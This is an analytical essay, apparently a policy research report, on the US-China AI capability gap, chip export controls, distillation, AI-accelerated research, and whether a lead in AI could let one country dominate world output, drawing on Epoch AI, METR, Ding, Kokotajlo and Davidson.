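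By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten, and the best one was 18 points behind the best American model. The gap had been 12 points little more than a month earlier, but the best American score had since risen by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. In October K3.1 Pro had been only three points behind the best closed model. Much of the increase from three points to 12 probably came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks for agents. Chinese models had done worse on the same kinds of test in CAISI's evaluation.

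The gap tends to shrink when a Chinese company releases a flagship model and to grow when American companies respond with their own, so estimates made in the week of a release are unreliable. On the broad tests, a fair estimate of the gap in mid-2026 is four to eight months, and it has probably grown since.

### How followers catch up

A follower can avoid much of the leader's cost because it knows that a result is possible, and often roughly how to reach it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several other companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its reasoning model, R1, and guesses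 that o1 took ten times as many.

Published methods and open weights also help the leader, because American companies can study DeepSeek's papers and models as easily as anyone else. Researchers move in both directions, and those who leave OpenAI take knowledge with them. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, adjusted for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A company that learned every secret of a rival's model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

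Training on a rival's outputs, often called distillation, favours the follower more clearly. A developer sends many questions to a leading model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1 itself. The smallest of the models DeepSeek trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough for this kind of training, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a company match broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. A developer still has to train its model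 by trial and error to make it reason well in many settings.

Observers disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak hacking results are consistent with the charge. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design changes. American companies strengthened their defences against copying in the summer of 2026, and some observers took the two quiet months that followed as proof of dependence. 佘 took K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since Moonshot had improved its model despite the defences. This improvement is good evidence that Chinese progress doesn't stop without fresh outputs to copy, but weaker evidence about past dependence, because Moonshot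 could have collected data before the defences went up.

Spies can also shorten a lead, but stolen designs take time to build. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, yet it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans. A thief who copied a model's weights, by contrast, would have the finished product at once and would need only enough chips to run it.

### Chip controls and the compute shortage

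Lack of compute is the main obstacle to catching up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a shortage slows the search for better methods as well as the training of the final model.

The US Commerce Department has tried to preserve this advantage since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The first rules limited a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used the H800 to train the base model for R1. In October 2023 the department changed its test and banned the H800, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

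The Trump administration has been less consistent. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the faster H200, and since January 2026 the department has judged applications for that chip case by case. As of May 2026 the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies could still rent the use of restricted chips abroad.

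The behaviour of Chinese companies is the best evidence that the controls have an effect. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published on its website (Anthropic, 2026), cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. It also cites a criminal case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Companies would hardly go to such trouble if domestic chips worked as well for them. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

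However, China came closer to the frontier during the years of the controls. DW says that its lag shrank from up to five years to a few months, and that the restrictions pushed its companies towards open models built on "good enough" technology. Some of the remaining lag may also reflect different priorities. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve industry and services and are not aiming for AGI.

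A steady gap can't settle the argument over the export controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them, and chip smuggling and renting have weakened them throughout. The controls may also have more effect as American companies open data centres with millions of chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow little for two or three years but is much less sure after that, since China may learn to make enough of its own chips.

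Anthropic is more confident. Its paper describes one version of 2028 in which the United States has tightened the controls, closed off foreign data centres and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other version, it has done none of this and leads by only a few months. A 12-month lead would be within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, but a 24-month lead would be far outside it. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's policy writing to religious doctrine, held without regard to contrary evidence.

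### Withheld models and AI that does AI research

A company can protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself, which also stops rivals from training on the model's outputs. Anthropic partly did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was skilled at hacking. But in June it put a model of the same class on general sale, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Companies that need revenue to pay for compute can't easily withhold a model for years.

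The leader can also use its best models to build better ones. 虎嗅网 reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1%. At OpenAI, each researcher's AI agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per day, up from half a day. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

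These figures measure how much work AI does, and the gain in speed is smaller. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be lower if agents have to wait for chips to run experiments, or higher if people do their share faster with AI's help. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the effect was perhaps noticeable but did not yet affect the competition much, and expected that to change within a few years.

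Followers can also use AI models for research. Chinese companies can use their own, and Anthropic says they use American ones too. The leader's advantage therefore comes only from how much more capable its private models are than those everyone else can use. This gap matters most when the leader also has more chips for experiments.

### From months to a difference in ability

The same time lag leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. To measure progress, METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then fits a curve to find the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is T months and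 a follower is L months behind, the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long as the follower can.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 32 |

The seven-month column uses the 2019 to 2025 trend from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last column is hypothetical. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the ratio for a follower six months behind stays at 3.2. If the doubling time shrinks and the lag doesn't, the ratio grows. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar acceleration on its own index, where the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. At the current pace, the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's first scenario would mean a ratio between 10 and 100.

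Being able to complete tasks 3.2 times as long does not make a country's AI 3.2 times as useful, or the country 3.2 times as powerful. The best public models METR has tested can complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours half the time, so a model six months behind would manage about eight and a half. People could often divide a longer job into pieces of that length and check each one. The two models might be equally good at customer service or translation, while in hacking the better one might succeed where the other always fails. The measure is also uncertain for long tasks. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. National power also depends on how many copies of a model a country can run, how widely its firms use them, and the many parts of its economy and armed forces that have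 little to do with AI.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages great enough to permit complete world domination. Many people expected such a lead only if one AI improved itself suddenly. If progress were gradual, they argued, trade and theft would spread each advance, rivals would stay close behind, and coalitions would offset whatever lead remained. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, putting the chance of such a lead at 30% or more even with gradual progress.

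Kokotajlo argues from military history, where ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. On several occasions since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest state could probably have defeated the entire world of thirty years before. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead had been, and at 100 times faster, about four months would be enough. The leader could use all published ideas as well as its own secrets, so it would only need more secrets than any single rival, not more inventions than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo also expected that leaks would not speed up along with research, and that investors would support a company for years while it kept its discoveries to itself. The second expectation has mostly been wrong so far, since the leading companies sell access to most of their best models.

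Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake, and wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that "my original argument was wrong". The argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research similarly speeds up both the leader and its rivals. When everyone discovers things ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead.

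The lag calculation gives the same result. Suppose the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8. If both countries share in the acceleration and the lag falls from six months to three, the ratio stays at 3.2. If only the leader accelerates and the follower remains six months behind, the ratio rises to 10. The dispute is therefore about how much of any acceleration stays private. Kokotajlo still thought that if a single company did 30% of the important research at the start, that would probably be enough to give it a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of gradual progress Kokotajlo had adopted, thought a company was unlikely to get that far ahead, but accepted that a major power might and could then easily win a war.

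The record so far lies between the two views. Chinese models were about seven months behind on average when METR's measure was doubling every seven months, which puts the leading models ahead by a factor of 2. At the current doubling speed, a lag of four to eight months puts them ahead by a factor of 2.2 to 4.7. The comparison is rough because the lag comes from broad benchmarks and the doubling time mainly from software tasks, but it suggests that China's lag in months has not grown, while the gap between what its best models and the leading models can do has widened.

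## How AI adoption changes a country's share of world output

A better model adds to a country's output only when people use it to produce something. A country whose models are six months behind could therefore gain more than the leader if its firms used them sooner and more widely. Political scientists debated the same issue about steam, electricity and computers long before modern AI.

### Two theories of technology and power

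Under leading-sector theory, a major invention creates a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles, steel or chemicals. The country that dominates innovation in that industry earns monopoly profits, which help it become the world's leading economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner as writing that great powers had become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". On this view, the United States is well placed because it has the best AI models and its companies design most of the world's AI chips.

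In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that this theory puts the decisive moment too early. A general-purpose technology raises productivity across an economy only after firms in many industries have learned to use it, which can take decades. The country that spreads it most widely gains the advantage, even if another country invented it. Ding first made the argument in a doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), which tests the two theories against each other on timing, the source of a country's advantage and the breadth of its growth.

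| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When growth arrives | Soon after the breakthrough | After a long delay |
| Source of advantage | Monopoly profits from innovation | Faster and wider adoption |
| Where growth occurs | A few new industries | Many industries, old and new |
| What a country needs | Advanced research, elite experts and guarded secrets | A broad base of engineering skills |

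Ding emphasizes the last row most. A few brilliant inventors can produce a breakthrough, but adapting it to thousands of different workplaces takes many ordinary engineers. Ding calls the schools, courses and institutes that train them "skill infrastructure".

### Three industrial revolutions

Britain's cotton output surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. But textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in British productivity and output per head, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Ding gives more credit to the spread of machinery and the factory system through industry as a whole than to cotton as a leading sector. Britain had the mechanics to build and maintain the machines, partly because mechanics' institutes taught working people at night.

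During the second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used to make many different goods, and to the country's large supply of mechanical engineers. Even in chemistry, American firms did more than German ones to apply the basic processes across industries. Yet even in the United States, according to Wellisz, industry was not widely electrified until decades after the electrical generator appeared in 1871.

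Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. Wellisz recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's dominance of consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. Ding finds that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990. Under leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it stopped catching up in output per head in the 1990s. Computers had spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, especially in services, and the gap in their use grew during that decade.

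Because three historical cases are few, Ding also ran a statistical test on a larger group of countries. It examines whether countries with a broader base of software engineering skills made more use of computers. The test does not cover the further claim that adoption decides which great power rises. That claim still depends on the historical cases, because there have been very few such rises to study.

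In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book is not a complete account of Britain's rise. It asks how new technology, if it was the driving force, made Britain the leader in productivity and economic efficiency. A country can lead in productivity and still produce a small part of the world's output, as Britain did in 1870.

### The critics and Ding's reply

Five scholars discussed the book in *Asia Policy* in October 2025, and Ding responded (Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). David Kang's objection matters most for shares of world output. He argued that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so it can match American output with a quarter of the output per head.

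Ding replied that the book measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency, much as Beckley's index does. By this standard Japan was a serious challenger. In the early 1990s its output per head peaked at about 85% of the American level, and its total output peaked at 71%. China's total output is now about 65% of America's, so Ding thinks China has further to go than Japan did.

Ding's two figures for Japan, 85% of American output per head and 71% of American total output, cannot use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per head would give it about 43% of American total output. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen at the time. China's position also depends on the choice of prices. Kang is right about total output, which is population multiplied by output per head. Ding's theory explains output per head but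 not population, so a large country could gain a bigger share of the world economy than a smaller country that used AI better.

Drezner accepted that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors but doubted that the book's new theory could guide policy. A general-purpose technology is easier to recognise after it has transformed an economy than before. If green energy turned out to spread more widely than AI, governments that had prepared for AI would have backed the wrong technology. The long delay is also a problem, because few politicians plan decades ahead. He also complained that the book leaves out politics, although new technology always creates winners and losers who fight over it.

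In reply, Ding pointed to methods for spotting such technologies early. One is to count how many classes of patent use vocabulary associated with the technology. He agreed that the politics needs more study and suggested that decentralised systems may be better at changing what they teach. He was less sympathetic to the complaint about usefulness, saying that his job was to explain how technology changes power and the policymakers' job was to act on it. He added that even governments that cannot plan for decades can avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's pool of AI engineers.

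Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen found a risk of circular reasoning in Ding's book. It does not specify in advance which training systems will work, so a reader could easily call a system effective just because adoption followed. Ding conceded that he had not specified this. The institutions ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees and had only their function in common. The two reviewers also asked what happens when a country adopts technology that depends on foreign platforms or standards. The book is about domestic institutions and mostly leaves this question aside.

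Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China in AI because its computer scientists work throughout the economy and its firms have adopted earlier information technology more fully. That judgement is based on skills and institutions, which change slowly. If AI itself can supply the skills, we can't infer from it which country will use AI more.

### AI that does the work of adoption

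Wei and Solingen asked whether AI is an exception, since it could replace workers so fast that it spreads mainly by being copied. People had to redesign factories to make good use of electricity, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and a more capable one might also plan the company's reorganisation. The scarce input would then be the compute to run the agents, and a shortage of engineers would matter much less. Population would also matter less, since a country could add AI workers by adding chips.

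This would make much of leading-sector theory apply again. The country with the best models and the most compute could also be the one that adopted AI fastest. The length of its lead would also matter more, because a follower seven months behind loses little if adoption takes thirty years but could lose a good deal if it takes two.

If the leader's companies sold such agents abroad, however, or if Chinese open-weight models could do the same work, other countries would also adopt AI quickly and shares of world output would change little. The leader's share would rise substantially only if it kept the best agents for its own firms or had many more chips to run them on.

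People's ability to use AI still seems to limit how much it raises productivity. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Yicai, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, described three groups of firms. Some had hired people to work out how to use AI but had little to show for it yet, so their productivity had fallen. Most were not using it at scale. Perhaps 10% had learned to use it well and had become much more productive. These firms could all buy much the same models, so the difference probably comes from how they used them, as Ding's theory would predict. Furman expects many of the struggling firms to follow a J-curve, in which productivity falls while a firm reorganises and then rises above its old level.

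### Who uses AI now

The clearest comparison between countries comes from programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI, applied it to more than 30 million changes by 160,097 developers on GitHub, and used the developers' locations to track adoption in each country. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions in the United States, and between 12% and 24% in Germany, France, India, Russia and China.

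China was at the bottom of that range. *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, Complexity Science Hub's announcement of the study in *Science*, puts AI's share of new code at 29% for the United States in early 2025 and 12% for China. India had been catching up quickly since 2023, while China and Russia moved more slowly.

The figures may understate Chinese adoption, since they miss code shared on Chinese sites. They also cover only one programming language and end before AI agents could reliably handle long tasks. Programmers are unusual workers, so China could lag in using AI for coding and still lead in using it in factories, where it has far more robots to connect to it.

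Widespread use of AI has brought modest gains. *Who is using AI to code?* estimates that AI increased the amount of code developers contributed online by 3.6%. Beginners used AI more, but the gains went mostly to experienced developers. This supports Ding's emphasis on skill, at least for the tools of that period.

The wider American economy is at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work completed in June, found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The United States may be ahead in adoption, but most adoption is still to come.

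### How much AI could add to output

The Council of Economic Advisers collected forecasts of how much AI will raise output above what it would otherwise be. The forecasts come from the economist Daron Acemoglu, papers by Alonso and colleagues and by Aldasoro and colleagues, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, and the consultancies Oxford Economics, McKinsey and PwC.

| Forecast | Gain in output | Period | Region |
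|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years | United States |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% | 10 years | United States |
| Oxford Economics, 2024 | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years | United States |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 2.4 to 4.1% | Long run | World |
| Alonso and colleagues, 2022 | 4.7 to 19.5% | Long run | United States |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% | 10 years | World |
| PwC, 2025 | 1 to 15% | 10 years | World |
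| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024 | 20 to 45% | 10 years | United States |

The highest forecast is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's highest. Different assumptions about how much of the economy AI will affect can explain much of such a gap. As a rough rule, the gain in output equals the share of the economy's costs that AI affects multiplied by the proportion by which AI reduces them. If AI cut the costs it affected by a quarter, output would rise by about 1.25% if it affected 5% of the economy and by about 20% if it affected 80%. The Council notes that Aldasoro and colleagues reach their forecast of 20 to 45% by assuming that AI will affect every sector at least somewhat.

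The forecasts also differ over which workers AI replaces. Alonso and colleagues give a wide range because they do not know whether AI will mostly replace skilled or unskilled workers. The American gain is larger if AI mostly replaces unskilled workers, because rich countries would pull away from poorer ones.

All eight forecasts assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The Council treats separately a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. The 45% gain from Aldasoro and colleagues, by contrast, is the total over ten years.

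Most of the forecasts are also old for such a fast-moving field. Acemoglu's dates from May 2024, when AI models could not do the day-long software tasks that the best ones now often complete. The lowest forecasts therefore probably underestimate what AI can do, though their estimates of how much of it firms will use within ten years could still be right.

The Council gives a weaker reason for dismissing the lowest forecasts. It says that AI investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But those forecasts are about the lasting gains from using AI. Spending on a data centre counts as output while the centre is being built, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

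### Gains so far

AI investment has also added less to American output than its size suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with one that had no data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which do not count towards American output, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the extra spending encouraged by the rise in AI companies' share prices brought the total to about 0.6%.

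Furman warns in *What If?*, which documents the simulations, that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because its equations are based on data from calmer times. Even so, the large share of imports is a good reason to expect a small effect. It also means that part of the American boom adds to the output of other countries, including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips.

These figures measure demand, and most of the gain would disappear if investment and share prices fell back. A lasting rise in America's share of world output would have to come from productivity. Furman sees signs of improvement in productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". In July he put AI's total contribution since 2019 at about half a percentage point.

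American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the speedup began before generative AI could have caused it. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes much of the speedup to firms letting go of workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021 in the hope of a quick recovery. Even if Furman's figure is right, AI would have raised a 25% share of world output by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

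### From a gain in output to a share of the world

A country's share of world output depends on how much its output grows relative to everyone else's. If its initial share is s and its output grows by a factor R relative to the rest of the world's, its new share is sR/(sR + 1 − s). The table starts from 25%, close to America's present share at market exchange rates, and includes two figures beyond the forecasts above. Furman expects labour productivity to grow by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, which would add about 10% to output over ten years if people worked the same hours. The Council also cites an estimate that information technology had raised American GDP by about 14% by 2010.

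| Gain relative to the rest of the world | Where the figure comes from | New share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Acemoglu's highest | 25.3% |
| 7% | Goldman Sachs | 26.3% |
| 10% | Furman's forecast over ten years | 26.8% |
| 14% | Information technology up to 2010 | 27.5% |
| 45% | Aldasoro and colleagues' highest | 32.6% |
| 200% | Output triples | 50% |

Under the highest forecast, the United States would produce about a third of world output, the share Cohen says it had after the Second World War. That would be relative preponderance by any historical standard. Under more typical forecasts, its share would change by one or two percentage points, a smaller shift than exchange rates can cause.

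These shares are all upper limits, because they leave out any gains other countries make from AI. Goldman Sachs's 7% is a forecast for the whole world, and if every country gained 7%, no country's share would change. If the United States gained 45% and everyone else 20%, its share would rise to only 28.7%. Information technology is a precedent. American companies led the industry for decades, but other countries bought computers too, and America's share of world output stayed near a quarter, though it might have fallen without that lead.

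A country that starts with 25% of world output has to triple its output relative to the rest of the world to reach half, the threshold for absolute preponderance. Over ten years, that requires growing about 11.6% a year faster than everyone else. If the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, the leader would have to grow by about 15%. Over twenty years, the required advantage falls to about 5.6% a year, but rivals would have twice as long to adopt the same technology. China, at 65% of American output, has about 16% of the world total, so it would need a fivefold relative rise, or growth about 18% a year faster than the rest of the world for ten years.

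None of the eight forecasts comes close to a threefold rise. Hanson's 45% a year would be fast enough, and a country growing at that rate while the rest grew by 3% would pass half of world output in a little over three years. But that figure describes a whole world in which machines do all the work. One country could gain that much on the others only if it had such machines and the others had none, or could afford to run far fewer.

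## Whether the leader could outgrow all other countries combined

A country with a quarter of world output could come to produce more than half of it if its growth kept speeding up and everyone else's did not. Tom Davidson describes how this might happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argues that the leading country in AI might eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other states would use force to stop the leader.

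### Why growth might speed up

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, but over the past ten thousand years the growth of the world economy has accelerated greatly. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributed the acceleration to a feedback loop in which extra output fed more people, who produced more output and more inventions. The loop weakened once people in richer societies began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to more workers.

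AGI could restore the loop if it did physical work through robots as well as intellectual work, which is how Davidson uses the term. A country could then spend part of its output on chips and robots, which would supply the labour to produce more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that, until now, a shortage of human labour has eventually limited what a growing stock of machines could produce. Robots that could build and run factories would remove that limit. People would have to help make the first robots, so growth would probably pick up gradually.

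Doubling the number of robots and chips would more than double output, because a larger economy can also do more research. Growth would therefore be superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps rising. If each doubling only doubled output, the growth rate would be high but constant.

### How a lead would widen

Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with a hyperbolic equation:

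Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k measures the strength of the feedback. The growth rate equals k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. The table shows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with k at 0.01 and t in years.

| Year | Larger country's output | Its growth rate | Smaller country's output | Its growth rate | Ratio |
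|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

The larger country's output would become infinite in year 50. No real economy can do that, so the equation can apply only until some limit slows growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes an earlier use of the same curve. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted it to two thousand years of world population, and the fitted curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date.

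The smaller country in the table stays exactly 50 years behind, reaching the larger country's starting output of 2 in year 50. Davidson gives a similar example with a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At 3% growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both countries later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large. The gap in output grows while the gap in time stays the same, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway. The argument therefore fails if the follower can shorten its lag.

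### Trade and the 50% threshold

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. But countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so Davidson accepts that the output of a whole trading bloc is what matters. Suppose the leader starts with 25% of world output and the other countries trade as one bloc with 75%. With starting outputs of 1 and 3, and k again at 0.01, the leader reaches 1.4 by year 30 and the bloc reaches 30, so the leader's share falls below 5%. If the other 75% were instead split equally among five economies that did not trade at all, the leader would have about 60% of world output by year 90.

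In this example, everyone has the same AI. A higher k for the leader could represent better AI, but a country with a quarter of world output would need a k more than three times the bloc's to win. Without that advantage, it would need more than 50% of world output before the contest began. Davidson doubts that it could reach that share by bargaining, because a country whose economy would shrink without trade has too little leverage to demand most of the gains from trade.

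Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take the United States past half of world output, and cites Britain, whose share rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution". A similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The calculation multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying the 25% share itself would give 200%. The ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, or 73% of the total. The same method takes China from 20% to two thirds.

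The arithmetic is sound, but Britain's rise is a weak precedent. Davidson's footnote measures its growth from 1% to 8% of world output between 1500 and 1900, a period that begins more than 250 years before the first factories. Over those four centuries Britain grew only about half a percent a year faster than the rest of the world, and in 1900 other countries still produced 92% of world output. To repeat that rise in ten years, the United States would have to grow about 23% a year faster than the rest of the world. By contrast, *The Global Transition*, a long-run projection based largely on population, gives the United States 14.4% of world output in 2100.

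A bloc could pass the threshold more easily. Davidson says that the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output, but the figures in the footnote add up to only 50.5%: 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. Without Australia the bloc would fall below half. Adding South Korea and Taiwan, which the list omits, would widen the margin a little.

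### Doing without other countries

No country makes everything that growth requires. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about printing circuits. Davidson's reply assumes that the leader already produces more than half of world output. If it stopped trading and every country's output fell to a third, its share would stay the same and it would still pull ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get terms that preserved its lead. If its economy doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon recover the lost output.

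The assumption that all countries would lose the same proportion of their output matters a great deal. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would drop to 50%. The others might well lose less than the leader, since they could keep trading with each other. A bloc that included the main chipmaking countries would be safer than the United States alone.

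### Imitation

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection, but is also least certain how strong it is. Japan and South Korea came close to the American level of output per head partly by copying technologies others had discovered. Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Robots would also be hard to protect from copying, because a buyer can take one apart.

AI might even encourage imitation. It would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for example, and many of the new robots would come from German factories. The American government could forbid such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese companies. Davidson concludes that the leader could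 outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent imitation. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or the United States and its allies might extend today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian states.

Many countries have been slow to catch up even without such an effort. Mali's output per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. But the poorest countries produce little of the world's output. To produce more than half of it, the leader has to stay ahead of the other large economies, which have far more engineers and factories to copy it with.

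In reply to the essay, Kokotajlo argued that people leak, steal and copy at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, a German company that spent months taking apart a new product would learn how to make something obsolete. Davidson answered that the Germans would also have AI, bought from American or Chinese companies, and that it would speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo thought that others would not have comparable AI until it was too late.

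Davidson conceded that if AI research accelerated fast enough, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and other countries could then be too slow to catch up by copying. But once software progress slowed, they would get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could still catch up if building robots and factories still had years to go.

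The hundredfold speed is an assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else held it back. Companies have so far sold most of their best models within months of developing them, which supports Davidson's view.

### The precedent of excluding others

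If a bloc outgrew everyone else, some of its members could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons why they might go ahead. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together. AI might help them make binding promises not to split again. Or the group might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the reasons based on shared ideology and a single country the most compelling.

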